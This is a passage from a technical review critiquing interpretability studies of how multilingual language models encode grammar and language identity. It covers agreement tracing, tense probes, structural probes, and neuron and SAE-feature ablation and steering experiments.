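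The translation experiment doesn't settle this either. One of its sentence types begins "The parents near the cars", where the verb must agree with "parents", not "cars". A model that gets this right has probably related the verb to its subject. But a feature that makes plural words more likely could change the verb without helping the model identify the subject. These results are good evidence for shared morphology (the grammatical forms of words) and weaker evidence for shared relations between words.

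Word endings survive shuffling, so a feature for plural nouns could still activate on shuffled sentences even though grammatical number matters for agreement. Brinkmann and colleagues didn't shuffle their sentences, so it is unclear how many of the shared features depend on word order.

### Carrying number from the subject to the verb

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov studied English subject-verb agreement by tracing grammatical number through Pythia 70M, a small model with six layers. They used prompts such as "The dogs that the woman sees", where the next verb should agree with "dogs" even though "woman" is closer. They measured the model's preference by comparing its probabilities for the singular and plural forms of 367 verbs.

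One study found plural features in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. At that point, the vector for "dogs" contains no information about the rest of the sentence, so these features must come from the token alone. The features also reflected word meaning. One was most active on plural words for people, such as "men" and "children", and another was active mostly on plural words for objects, such as "balloons" and "trucks".

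Attention then carries the information to where the model predicts the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov tested this by giving a feature on a plural subject the value it had in the matching singular sentence. A later feature, which helps select plural verbs at the end of the prompt, moved on average 75% of the way to its singular value. The information sometimes went straight from the subject to the last token and sometimes passed through the word right after the subject.

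One feature promoted plural verbs only when other words separated the subject from the verb. When the verb came right after the subject, the model could use the subject's own features without moving information between tokens.

The calculation that makes a verb agree with a plural noun uses both token information and a relation between words. One feature marks the noun as plural, another favours a plural verb, and attention connects them. A list of active features would include both features but not the connection between them. The activation rates that LAPE and SAE-LAPE use contain even less information.

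Solinsky and Pakhomov found similar plural features in the embeddings of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with one dominant feature. On prompts like the one about the dogs, giving a plural subject the singular value of that feature moved verb choice 56% of the way towards the singular in Gemma and 46% in Llama. The reverse change moved it 26% of the way towards the plural in Gemma and 69% in Llama. In all three models, nearly all the number features they found in the embeddings marked the plural, which suggests the models treat the singular as the default.

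The full route from noun to verb has been traced only in Pythia, and all the prompts were in English. Models may handle agreement differently in Hindi, where the verb can agree with the object, as *paṛhī* ("read") does with *kitāb* ("book").

### Tense across language families

Models can also share representations of grammar across some languages but not others. *TenseLoC* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin et al., 2025) studied past, present and future tense in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences in eight languages, including Hindi and Thai. Classifiers that predicted tense from the model's activations transferred best between languages of the same family.

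The researchers also gave the model a complete sentence followed by the beginning of the same sentence, such as "Lily the cat relaxed on the mat and she", which the model had to continue with a verb in the right tense. They added noise to the parts of the input that indicated tense, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. Restoring the attention output near layer 16 recovered the correct verb best, so attention seems important for tense as well as number.

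Tumurchuluun and colleagues later identified SAE features associated with English words such as "did" and "will". This association is limited evidence that the features track tokens, because the selection method partly explains it. The method required features both to help predict tense and to point in a similar direction to the model's vectors for particular tokens. A more abstract tense feature, with no close match among the tokens, could have failed the second requirement.

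### Relations across a sentence

Other researchers have looked for a sentence's whole grammatical structure instead of one property. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues used structural probes to try to reconstruct a sentence's dependency tree. Each link in the tree joins a word to another that depends on it. In "The nurse thanked the driver", "nurse" and "driver" are each one link from "thanked" and two links from each other.

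The probe learns a matrix B that makes distances between word vectors match distances in the tree:

‖B(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the model's vectors for the two words. The probe then joins all the words into the tree with the shortest total distance. Its score is the share of true links it recovers, regardless of their direction or grammatical type.

On English newspaper text, BERT scored highest, at 0.815. Two models that read only from left to right came close, with 0.776 for GPT-2 and 0.783 for the larger GPT-J. The probes did well on fixed expressions and on the link between a passive verb and its auxiliary, but badly on links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "The cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven".

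The distance between the related words explained much of the difference. In the regression for BERT, doubling a relation's typical distance lowered its expected score by about 17 percentage points, with the other factors held constant. Scores were also lower for relations whose head (the word that the other one depends on) varied more in meaning. Each extra bit of this variety lowered the expected score by about eight points.

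Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of variety as a limit on abstraction. A fully abstract representation of "object of a verb" should work equally well for a few similar verbs and for many different ones. It's also possible that the model represents the relation well but a single matrix can't extract it for such different words. Either way, the probe's success seems to depend on the particular words as well as the grammar.

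As a control, they applied the same method to the RoBERTa model that Sinha and colleagues had trained on fully shuffled sentences. The score was only 0.093, which is roughly chance, since a random tree for a 20-word sentence would recover a tenth of the links on average. Fixed expressions fell from among the best-recovered relations to among the worst.

BERT and RoBERTa differ in more than the order of their training text, and the researchers didn't report a score for a normally trained RoBERTa. But all five models trained on normal text scored at least 0.762, so the other differences are unlikely to explain much of the gap. The control shows that the probe can't reconstruct trees from co-occurrence within sentences alone, and that the model needs to have learned from ordered text.

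This doesn't contradict Verma and colleagues, because a structural probe uses the model's whole vector for each word. Information about a grammatical relation can be spread over hundreds of dimensions without any single neuron or SAE feature representing it. But Vigneaux and colleagues acknowledge that a probe's success doesn't prove that the model uses the structure.

### Word order and output language

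*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes an experiment that changed Llama 3 8B's word order partly independently of its language. The researchers gave the model two translation prompts. One asked for "I saw the green car" in French and stopped after *J'ai vu la*, where the next word should be the noun *voiture* ("car"). The other asked for "I saw the red chair" in Dutch and stopped after *Ik zag de*, where the next word should be the adjective *rode* ("red").

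They copied activations from the Dutch prompt into the French one, one layer at a time. The most likely next word depended on the layer:

| Layer copied | Most likely next word | Word order | Language | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 14 | *voiture* ("car") | Noun first | French | Green car |
| From 14 | *verte* ("green") | Adjective first | French | Green car |
| From 17 | *groene* ("green") | Adjective first | Dutch | Green car |
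| From 19 | *rode* ("red") | Adjective first | Dutch | Red chair |

At layer 14, the model therefore switched to the Dutch word order while still producing a French word. The researchers repeated the experiment with other languages, two other models, and sentences that tested the position of objects and modal verbs. Word order changed before language, and language before content, in eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type. The exception was Llama 3 8B with objects and verbs, where word order and language changed at the same layer.

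They also found attention heads in Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B that strongly affected word order but had little effect on the output language. Such components would be easy to miss in a search for language-associated units, because a signal for placing the noun before the adjective would work for French, Italian and Vietnamese.

This experiment tests syntax only narrowly, by measuring which of two words comes next. It can't distinguish a rule about adjectives and nouns from a signal to mention the colour before the object. The effect on word order alone was also generally modest, and it was negligible in mGPT, the smallest model. Still, the result is direct evidence that a model can process some information about word order separately from the language it is about to write in.

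### What the typology probes measure

Verma and colleagues looked for grammatical information in the language-associated units themselves, using lang2vec, a database of language properties that include family membership, syntax and phonology (the sound system). The syntactic properties describe whole languages, for instance whether the verb usually comes after its object.

For each unit, they averaged its activation over all the tokens in a language's text, giving one number per language. They then used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients, to predict each property from that number:

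property of language k ≈ β × average activation in language k

They fitted β on some of the languages and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times. The score is R², the share of the variation between languages that the prediction explains. For each unit, they took the best score in each family of properties, then averaged these scores over a group of units.

A unit could score well without processing any grammar. Of the eleven languages in the romanization experiment, six usually put the verb last: Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Japanese and Korean. If a unit were equally active in the first four and inactive in the other seven, an ordinary regression on its activity would give an R² of about 0.48 for this property. But the unit could be responding to common Indo-Aryan words, or indicating that a text is in one of those four languages.

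Testing on held-out languages doesn't solve this problem. If the probe learns from Hindi, Bengali and Urdu that the unit's activity correlates with a final verb, it will predict correctly for Marathi. Related languages share vocabulary and sounds as well as syntax, so the same unit could score well in all three families of properties. Holding out the whole Indo-Aryan group would be a harder test.

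Taking the best score also inflates the results. With eleven languages and random activations, an ordinary regression on one property gives an R² above 0.36 about 5% of the time, but the best of 20 independent properties would exceed 0.36 about 64% of the time. Testing on held-out languages makes high scores by chance less likely, but the best of many scores is still likely to be partly luck, and each test would involve only two or three languages. This inflation should affect different groups of units similarly, so it mainly makes it hard to interpret the size of the scores and comparisons between families of properties.

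The shuffling results give another reason to doubt that the probe measures syntactic processing. Verma and colleagues compared neurons selected only on normal text, only on shuffled text, or on both. All three groups had similar scores. If high scores came from processing normal sentence structure, the neurons selected only on shuffled text should have done worse. The result makes more sense if the probe mostly detects which languages a neuron favours.

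Verma and colleagues describe the results for SAE features in two different ways. In the main text, they say that the three groups are comparable here too. In the appendix, they say that features selected on only one version of the text score higher than those selected on both. Neither description suggests a special role for normal word order, since features found only on shuffled text do as well as those found only on normal text.

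The appendix result could come from how many languages each feature is active in. A feature active only in Hindi would have an R² of about 0.08 for verb-final order in the eleven-language example, compared with 0.48 for one active in all four Indo-Aryan languages. Features shared by related languages are also more likely to cross a selection threshold. Verma and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

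Their baseline also has two definitions. In the main text it is all the neurons selected in either condition, but in the appendix it is every neuron in the layer. If the appendix is right, the baseline may be low only because most neurons don't favour particular languages, which is why the selection left them out.

The romanization probes showed a clearer difference. Units selected on both native and romanized text had the highest scores, which Verma and colleagues interpret as a sign of deeper linguistic structure. But English and Spanish text hardly changes under romanization, so units for these languages may be overrepresented in that group. Units selected on both kinds of text may also be better indicators of language or language family, which would raise their scores even if they were not sensitive to grammar within a sentence.

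Testing units within a single language would avoid many of these problems. Researchers could choose Russian nouns that have the same form as subjects and as objects, and compare a Russian unit's activation on each noun in the two roles. The language, script and noun would be the same, so a consistent difference would be much better evidence that the unit responds to the grammar of the sentence.

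## What do ablations show about what the features do?

A unit can respond to Hindi grammar without affecting what the model writes. Researchers test a unit's effect by changing its value while the model runs and measuring how the model's predictions change. Verma and colleagues did this for neurons from their shuffling and romanization experiments, but not for SAE features. They concluded that neurons selected on both normal and shuffled text matter more to the model than neurons selected only on normal text.

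### Zero ablation, mean replacement and random controls

Zero ablation sets the chosen neurons to zero on every token. Mean replacement gives each neuron a fixed value, usually its average over some set of texts. Verma and colleagues used zero ablation for the neurons from the shuffling experiment. For the neurons from the romanization experiment, they used mean replacement, setting the neurons to their English averages on Hindi text and to their Hindi averages on English text. They changed the chosen neurons in all layers at once.

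The effect of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the neuron's own. Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 on Hindi perfective verbs, 3 on other Hindi words and 0 on English. Setting it to zero removes both the general signal for Hindi and the extra signal for the verbs. Setting it to its Hindi average removes only the difference between the verbs and the other Hindi words, so it better tests whether the model uses the neuron for grammar. Neither of Verma and colleagues' methods separates the two signals.

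They measured the damage by comparing perplexity before and after the ablation, on the first 100 FLORES+ examples in each language. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens))

A ratio of 1 means no change. A ratio of 2.79 means the average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rose by about 1.03.

Removing any neurons can change perplexity, so the control for each set was the same number of neurons drawn at random from the whole model. These controls match the sets only in number. A neuron that LAPE selects is active on a large share of tokens in some language, while a random neuron is usually less active, so removing the random neuron may do less damage regardless of what either one encodes. A closer control would use neurons from the same layers with similar activation rates but no preference for particular languages.

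### Neurons that survive shuffling

The table gives the perplexity ratios that Verma and colleagues report, with the ratio for the random control in brackets:

| Model | Language | Neurons selected on both normal and shuffled text | Neurons selected only on normal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 1.12 (0.95) | 0.96 (1.04) |
| | Hindi | 2.79 (1.06) | 1.08 (0.95) |
| | French | 1.12 (1.03) | 0.94 (0.96) |
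| | Chinese | 1.22 (0.96) | 0.94 (0.98) |
| Llama 3 8B | English | 0.93 (0.99) | 0.83 (0.99) |
| | Hindi | 4.35 (1.02) | 0.86 (1.02) |
| | French | 0.96 (0.96) | 0.87 (1.02) |
| | Chinese | 1.24 (0.99) | 0.93 (0.98) |
| Gemma 2 2B | English | 3.05 (0.31) | 0.80 (0.31) |
| | Hindi | 1.11 (0.95) | 0.40 (2.56) |
| | French | 1.55 (0.95) | 1.26 (1.40) |
| | Chinese | 0.84 (0.15) | 0.08 (3.15) |

The results for Llama 3.2 1B fit the paper's conclusion. Removing the neurons that survive shuffling raises perplexity in all four languages, most in Hindi, while removing those that don't has little effect. However, the two groups probably differ in size, and removing more neurons tends to do more damage. If the overlap between the normal and shuffled selections is about 0.60, roughly three times as many neurons survive as drop out. Removing random subsets of equal size from each group would show whether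 group size explains the difference.

In Llama 3 8B, the effect holds for Hindi and Chinese, but perplexity falls slightly for English and French. This may be because many of the Hindi and Chinese neurons help the model produce a particular script, whereas English and French share their script with other languages in the comparison.

The Gemma 2 2B results are harder to interpret because the random controls vary so much. Removing one random set cut Chinese perplexity to 0.15 of its original value, and removing another roughly tripled it. Removing the Chinese neurons that survive shuffling lowered perplexity to 0.84 of its original value, which counts as harmful only in comparison with the first random set. The two English rows also have identical control results, which is odd if the controls match neuron sets of different sizes.

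Some of the p-values are as low as 10⁻⁸¹, but they don't show how unusual the target set is among random sets. Verma and colleagues report one control result per comparison, and their t-test measures whether the difference between the target and that control is consistent across 100 texts. To find out how unusual the target set is, they would need to draw hundreds of random sets and count how many do as much damage when ablated.

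### An implausible starting point

The tables give both the ratio and the average change in perplexity, which makes it possible to estimate the perplexity before ablation. For English in Llama 3.2 1B, removing the neurons that survive shuffling raised perplexity by 272.3 and gave a ratio of 1.116, so

original perplexity ≈ 272.3 / (1.116 − 1) ≈ 2,350

This figure is calculated from the tables, and Verma and colleagues do not report it themselves. It is approximate because it combines two separate averages, but the other English results for this model give similar values, between about 2,260 and 2,400.

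A perplexity of about 2,350 is implausible for ordinary English, because it means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among that many equally likely tokens. Andrylie and colleagues measured a perplexity of 40.09 for the same model on English text from another part of FLORES+. For Hindi they measured 9.92, while the ablation tables imply more than 1,000. The implied English values for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B are lower, mostly between 240 and 310, but still very high.

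A missing start-of-text marker, a few extreme texts or an error in the calculation could each explain this, but the paper doesn't describe the calculation in enough detail to tell which. Whatever the cause, the ratios may not describe a model working normally. When a model is confidently wrong, almost any disturbance that makes it less confident can lower its perplexity, which could explain why removing neurons so often seems to improve the predictions.

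### Fluent output in mixed scripts

When Verma and colleagues removed the Hindi neurons that are still selected on shuffled text, the models sometimes wrote words in mixed scripts. Llama 3.2 1B wrote the Hindi word for "tenants" as किरायedarों, with Latin letters in the middle, and Gemma 2 2B wrote "Stanford" as 斯坦ford, half in Chinese characters. Random ablations, and ablations of the neurons selected only on normal text, didn't cause this mixing. Because Gemma's output remained fluent, Verma and colleagues concluded that the neurons "are not responsible for syntactic behavior".

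The mixed words are good evidence that these neurons help keep the script consistent. The evidence about syntax is much weaker. The word for "tenants" does keep the plural ending that Hindi requires before the next postposition, but the model was repeating the opening of its prompt, so it could have copied the ending without using any grammar. Other continuations switched to English, so their fluency isn't evidence about Hindi grammar. Some weren't fluent at all, including one that repeated the fragment "कional DNA" three times.

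The published examples are also short, and there is no count of grammatical errors before and after ablation. If a neuron helps with agreement but isn't essential to it, removing it might cause a few more errors, which would be easy to miss in a small selection of outputs.

### Testing grammar with minimal pairs

Perplexity measures every kind of prediction at once, including spelling, script, vocabulary, topic and grammar. A more specific test would use minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ only in whether they follow a grammatical rule. In *Mohan ne kitāb paṛhī* ("Mohan read the book"), for example, replacing *paṛhī* with the masculine *paṛhā* breaks the verb's agreement with *kitāb*. The model's preference for the correct sentence is

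preference = ln P(grammatical) − ln P(ungrammatical)

The following invented numbers show how perplexity and grammar can come apart:

| | Probability of *paṛhī* | Probability of *paṛhā* | Odds in favour of the correct form | Increase in loss on *paṛhī* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 8% | 1% | 8 to 1 | |
| After removing set A | 2% | 0.25% | 8 to 1 | 1.39 |
| After removing set B | 4% | 4% | 1 to 1 | 0.69 |

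Removing set A raises the loss twice as much as removing set B, but it doesn't change the model's preference for the correct agreement form. Removing set B eliminates that preference. Set A would therefore seem more important if judged by perplexity.

The test would need both masculine and feminine objects, so that a general preference for one ending couldn't produce a good score. It should also include unusual combinations of noun and verb, because a model could learn that *kitāb* and *paṛhī* often occur together without learning the agreement rule. Pairs of grammatical sentences with different meanings, such as "Mohan read the book" and "Mohan ate the book", would show whether an ablation harms only grammar or all fine distinctions between sentences.

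Running this test on both groups of neurons would be especially useful. If the neurons selected only on normal text carry syntactic information, removing them should weaken the model's preference for correct sentences, even though it barely changes perplexity. If the neurons that survive shuffling track only tokens or script, removing them should lower the probability of both verb forms by about the same factor.

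### Replacing script-sensitive neurons

For the romanization experiment, Verma and colleagues compared neurons selected on both native and romanized text with those selected only on native text. These are the perplexity ratios after they replaced the neurons' values with averages from the other language:

| Model | Text | Selected on both native and romanized text | Selected only on native text |
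|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| | Hindi | 1.05 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | English | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| | Hindi | 1.06 | 7.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B | English | 0.90 | 5.21 |
| | Hindi | 2.23 | 0.68 |

Replacing the neurons selected only on native Hindi had the largest effect on Hindi text in both Llama models, but in opposite directions. Verma and colleagues explain the fall to 0.31 in the 1B model by a switch to English, which is easier for the model to predict. They explain the rise to 7.74 in the 8B model partly by switches into other languages, such as Bengali.

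This explanation works only if they measured perplexity on text the model generated. They describe measuring it on FLORES+ examples, where the Hindi text stays the same. A model that assigns more probability to English should have higher perplexity on that text. The generated examples do show that the neurons affect the choice of language, but if the text was fixed, the ratio of 0.31 remains unexplained.

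Romanization leaves English text unchanged, as it does Spanish, so the English neurons "selected only on native text" aren't neurons that stop responding when the script changes. The English ratios of 1.50 and 5.21 therefore aren't evidence of what such neurons do.

The paper also gives two different accounts of the neurons selected on both kinds of text. The main text says that neurons stable under changes of script or word order are "necessary for generation", but the appendix says that representations not tied to script "are not causally important in generation". The small effects in the Llama models fit the appendix better, while the ratio of 2.23 for Hindi in Gemma fits the main text.

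Mean replacement is a poor way to decide between these accounts. If a neuron averages 2.0 in Hindi and 1.9 in English, replacing one average with the other hardly changes its typical contribution, even if the model depends heavily on that neuron. Zero ablation would remove the contribution. Verma and colleagues used zero ablation for one experiment and mean replacement for the other, so the two sets of ratios aren't directly comparable.

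### Removing and steering SAE features

Deng and colleagues removed SAE features by a method called directional ablation. For a feature with direction d, scaled to length 1, they changed the model's activation vector x to

x′ = x − d(d·x)

Directional ablation removes everything in a model's activation that lies along a feature's direction, whether or not the feature is active in the SAE. Removing the top two features for a language in this way, one layer at a time, raised the loss much more for that language than for the others, though the size of the effect varied widely between layers.

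In some layers, removing two French features together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of their separate effects. On Spanish and Japanese text, the combined effect was about equal to the sum. This suggests the two features partly compensate for each other in French, so the effect of removing only one can understate its role. The paper doesn't describe a control with random features, and cross-entropy loss, like perplexity, doesn't isolate grammar.

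Andrylie and colleagues changed many features across all layers at once by adding a multiple of each feature's direction to the activations:

x′ = x + α z_max d

Here z_max is the feature's highest value in their texts. A negative α suppresses the feature. Unlike setting the feature to zero, this subtracts the same amount on every token, even where the feature was inactive.

Suppressing the Hindi features in Llama 3.2 1B with α at −0.1 raised perplexity by 20.8 on Hindi and 27.4 on Turkish. Hindi perplexity is normally much lower, so it roughly tripled, while Turkish perplexity rose by about 45%. Suppressing the Hindi neurons with the same α raised perplexity by only 5% on Hindi but 33% on Turkish. Yet when Verma and colleagues zeroed Hindi neurons in the same model, perplexity nearly tripled. The method of intervention can therefore change both how much perplexity rises and which language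 is most affected.

Andrylie and colleagues came closest to testing sentence understanding with XWinograd, in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to and guessing gives 50% accuracy. Suppressing the Portuguese features in every layer, with α at −0.2, reduced accuracy from 66% to 52% in Portuguese and from 81% to 51% in English. When they suppressed the features only in layers 3 to 13, accuracy was 60% in Portuguese and 79% in English. Suppressing the French features in every layer left French accuracy unchanged. A rise in perplexity is therefore a poor guide to whether the model can no longer understand sentences.

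Adding features can also change the language of the output. When Andrylie and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 1B while it was writing code, it sometimes wrote comments and quoted text in the target language but kept the programming commands in English. Stronger steering produced the target language more often, but it also produced more incoherent text. Deng and colleagues got better control by applying a separate steering vector only to tokens where SAE features for the original language were active.

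Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, asked three models to translate English sentences without naming the target language, and steered the output with one SAE feature at a time. The output was in the intended language 92% of the time on average. However, Llama 3.1 8B scored 22.6 BLEU for steered French translations, compared with 44.0 when the prompt asked for French. The steered models mostly translated the sentence correctly but often continued with meaningless text.

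In a second experiment, Llama answered questions about English passages. It answered in German 38% of the time with steering, 36% when asked to use German, and 84% with both. Under all three methods, 71% to 75% of the German answers were correct, so the steered feature seems to influence the choice of language without greatly changing comprehension. GPT-4 judged only whether the answers were correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering affected their grammar. Zwirner and colleagues also chose the features that performed best, which probably makes steering look somewhat more reliable than it is.

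### Different ways of choosing important neurons

LAPE selects neurons by how often they are active, and an active neuron may contribute little to the output. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, therefore chose neurons by tracing the model's output backwards and estimating how much each neuron contributed to it. They looked for neurons whose contributions were unusually concentrated in certain inputs in one language. They then set these neurons to zero in Llama 2 7B and compared the damage with that from LAPE neurons and random neurons, using the following multiple-choice tests:

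| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Vietnamese, chosen by LAPE | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Vietnamese, chosen by CRANE | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random, same number as for Vietnamese | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |
| Chinese, chosen by LAPE | 45.9% | 34.1% | 37.8% |
| Chinese, chosen by CRANE | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Random, same number as for Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

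Removing the LAPE neurons made almost no difference, and removing random neurons often did more harm. Removing CRANE's Vietnamese neurons lowered Vietnamese accuracy to chance, which is about 25% on these tests, but English accuracy also fell and Chinese lost about two thirds of its margin above chance. The damage was less specific to Vietnamese than it appears from the raw percentages.

For Chinese, CRANE did worse than random selection. Removing its Chinese neurons lowered Vietnamese accuracy more than Chinese accuracy, and removing random neurons lowered Chinese accuracy about twice as much as removing CRANE's did. Le and Li's own measure of selective damage was 0.078 for CRANE's Chinese neurons and 0.153 for the random ones.

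Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, compared two ways of ranking neurons as part of an audit of 17 models, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The main ranking multiplied a neuron's activation a by the gradient of the loss L, which measures how quickly the loss changes with the activation:

importance = average of |a × ∂L/∂a|

This estimates how much setting the neuron to zero would change the loss. The researchers removed the neurons ranked highest for English or Chinese and measured the loss on both languages.

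Removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese significantly more than on English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons raised the loss on English significantly more than on Chinese in only five. In Llama 3.2 1B, for instance, removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 6.0 more than the loss on English, while removing the English neurons did not clearly affect English more than Chinese.

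The pattern changed when Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by how much more strongly they activated in one language than in the other. Of the nine models they tested this way, seven showed a significant selective effect for Chinese, and seven showed one for English. They conclude that most models contain neurons whose removal selectively harms a language, but that the strength and direction of the difference between English and Chinese depend on how the neurons are ranked.

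The audit used only 44 sentences per language, 12 of them for testing, so its estimates for individual models are uncertain. Some ablations also did too much damage to show what the neurons encode. In one example from Llama 3.1 8B, removing Chinese neurons raised the average loss on a Chinese sentence by 10.7, which multiplies perplexity by more than 40,000. A model in that state has lost nearly all its ability to predict Chinese script, words and grammar. Minimal pairs would be more informative after a milder ablation, when the model can still predict Chinese words but might have lost some of its ability to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.
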